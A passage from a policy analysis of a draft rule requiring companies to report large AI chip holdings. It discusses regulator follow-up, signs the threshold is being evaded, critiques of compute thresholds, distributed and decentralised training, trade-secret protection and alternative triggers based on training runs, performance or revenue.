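An official should first compare the report with the sellers' and cloud providers' lists and settle any difference with the company, then find out what the chips are for. The BIS proposal offers a workable timetable, with 30 days to answer questions, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.

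The developer that rents from three clouds files on 16 May, and the regulator sends its questions by the end of the month. The answers are due by the end of June, two months after the third contract. If the developer started its training run on 1 May, it would need about six more months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the regulator would have time to ask for safety tests before the run ended.

A bigger group, with 500,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in only six days, so questions sent after delivery would arrive too late. For buyers of that size, the regulator should ask about training plans as soon as the order appears in a report, and request notice before each large run.

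Most reports will need no further action. If a retailer explains that it uses its chips to recommend products, and its sites and power use are consistent with that, the official can file the report and check the next update. The official should refer a developer planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations to whichever body tests frontier models. If a company can't account for its chips, an inspector should visit.

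The reports would be most useful for finding companies the regulator doesn't already know about. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models. Such a survey misses any company the regulator hasn't identified, but the draft applies to any group that reaches the threshold.

### Signs that the trigger is failing

The clearest sign that the trigger was failing would be a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, from a developer that never filed. Whenever a model above that threshold becomes public, the regulator should check whether its developer filed and, if so, how many months before the model became public the first report arrived. It should do the same when journalists or customs records reveal a large buyer.

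A second check uses the sellers' lists. The number of buyers normally falls gradually with size, so somewhat more groups should have 8,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents than 10,000 to 12,000. If the lists show 40 groups just below the threshold and five just above it, companies are probably adjusting their purchases or ownership to stay under it. Some may only want to avoid paperwork, but the regulator would still lose track of them.

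The lists can also fail to account for some chips. If designers report selling 2 million H100-equivalents in a year, and the buyers' reports and smaller sales cover only 1.6 million, a fifth are unaccounted for. The regulator should publish this percentage every year. It doesn't identify any company, and outsiders could use it to judge whether the reports are complete.

### Weak proxies and efficient models

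Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that computing power is the wrong thing to measure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called it "a poor measure of AI model risk". ITIF points out in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little threat, while a better-performing model trained with less could be far more dangerous. ITIF would set thresholds by performance and adjust them as AI improves.

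A performance threshold would measure the danger more directly, but it would come too late to prompt an audit or risk assessment before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists prompting these early checks among the uses of a compute threshold. A compute threshold that banned a model would have to track danger closely. The draft can be less exact because a false alarm would only require a company to describe its chips and answer questions.

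ITIF also worries about open-source projects, which don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership. This is less of a problem for a rule about chips than for one about models, because a project whose volunteers only write code has no chips to report.

Efficient models are a more serious problem. *Beyond Training* argues that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in one design may need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute to answer each question. It also cites research on building a frontier model with less training, for example by fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one.

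Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, and 100 H100s do so in 290 days. To cover every buyer that could train a model with that many operations, the threshold would therefore have to fall to 100 H100s, the smallest sale that the draft records. Thousands of universities and ordinary businesses might then have to file reports.

A company that serves millions of users with such a model will probably need enough chips to trigger a report anyway. But someone who uses the model for a few harmful tasks won't need that many, and the draft would miss them even with a slightly lower threshold.

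### Training spread over distant sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small batch of data, which requires very fast links. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and start again from the same point. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its developers found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance, which cuts communication by a factor of 500.

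How training across several sites affects reporting depends on who owns the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centers from decentralised training, in which many participants contribute chips. Training across data centers weakens cluster-based rules but doesn't affect the draft, which adds up a group's chips wherever they are.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over slow links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Under the 2024 proposal, machines counted as one cluster only if their links ran above 300 gigabits per second, at least 60 times as fast. Four sites connected only by links like Google's would therefore have counted as four separate clusters.

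In Google's real-world tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. Google's figures for bandwidth across eight data centers, and for how well training continues when hardware fails, come from simulations. A 12-billion-parameter model is small by frontier standards, so the experiment doesn't show that the largest runs would work as well.

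Developers have a reason to split training across sites, because single sites are running short of power and space. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect distant data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge individual sites to several gigawatts first.

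The two firms that pool 6,000 chips each could still train a model together if their sites were far apart. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty grows by the same factor each time the number of sites doubles, two sites need about 1.14 times as much compute as one, because 1.14 cubed is roughly 1.5. Their run would take about 280 days instead of 245. That is still close to the nine-month limit, so the clause on joint runs would be worth having even for firms in different cities.

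Open networks are harder to deal with. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. The model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. Many participants in such a network may have too few chips to appear in any record, and no company directs them all.

These networks are still small. The largest that Epoch AI found in December 2025 achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s under the draft's assumptions. It would need three and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The largest completed decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI thinks the networks are unlikely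 to collect enough compute to catch up this decade.

At anything near that rate, though, a network could pass 10,000 H100-equivalents within a year. The draft could require whoever coordinates a network to report its average size over 30 days. This would work if a company runs the network and pays participants, but less well if the network relies on software that anyone can copy and run without a coordinator.

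*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs. Monitoring network traffic may not help much, because sites that rarely exchange data leave little to detect. In one decentralised run, participants exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

### Trade secrets and unused reports

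Reports filed under the draft would reveal valuable secrets months before the chips arrive, because a company's orders show where and how fast it plans to expand. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the reports required by its own proposal would be "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act would have barred their publication unless the President decided that secrecy was contrary to national defence. CCIA wanted more protection, including an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, and a safer way to file than the email address in the proposal.

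Those requests are reasonable and easy to meet. The draft could also leave exact addresses off the form and have officials ask for them only when needed. The lists from sellers and cloud providers are the greater risk, as with any central register. A government that can't protect these lists could leave them with the companies and inspect a sample, but it would then lose its best way of finding the developer with three cloud providers if that developer didn't file.

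Another fear is that the agency will collect the reports and do nothing with them. Investigators open only a small share of cash reports, as the section on cash and handguns explains, and CCIA warned that quarterly notices would give BIS a lot to review quickly. The volume here is manageable, because if each of 500 filings took an official ten hours, the work would need about three full-time staff.

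The law should still require the regulator to open every report within 30 days and to publish how many led to questions, inspections or safety tests. The law could also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. An expiry date would press the agency to show what it had learned, although finding few problems in five years might only mean that companies had behaved well.

### Triggers based on training runs, models or revenue

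A drafter could avoid counting chips and base the report on what a developer does, makes or earns.

| Trigger | When the first report can arrive | Who knows the figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held, rented or on order | At the binding order | The buyer, partly its sellers and clouds | Efficient models |
| Training run | When the developer plans it | The developer | Nobody else can easily check the figure |
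| Model performance | After training and testing | The developer and any outside testers | The model already exists |
| Developer revenue | After the financial year | The company and its auditors | Well-funded developers with no sales |

A training-run trigger is closer to the government's purpose and produces very few reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. The trigger would also cover the two firms that pool their chips, if the rule counts their joint run as one. But a company can argue about where a run begins and ends. CCIA complained that BIS had not defined "training run" clearly and asked for a list of activities that don't count as one.

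A revenue test is easy to audit and spares small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a labour law that exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from certain record-keeping duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. But a new developer could raise billions of dollars and rent 12,000 H100s before it had any revenue. The draft trigger would require it to report in the first weeks, while a revenue test would exempt it until it had customers.

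A purchase trigger is therefore best used to decide which buyers to ask about training runs. If a company reports 12,000 H100s and says it plans no large run, the regulator can later check that statement against the models the company releases. A performance test could then determine which finished models need safeguards, including efficient ones from developers too small to appear in the purchase reports. Revenue is best used to limit how much paperwork a small company has to do after it has reported.
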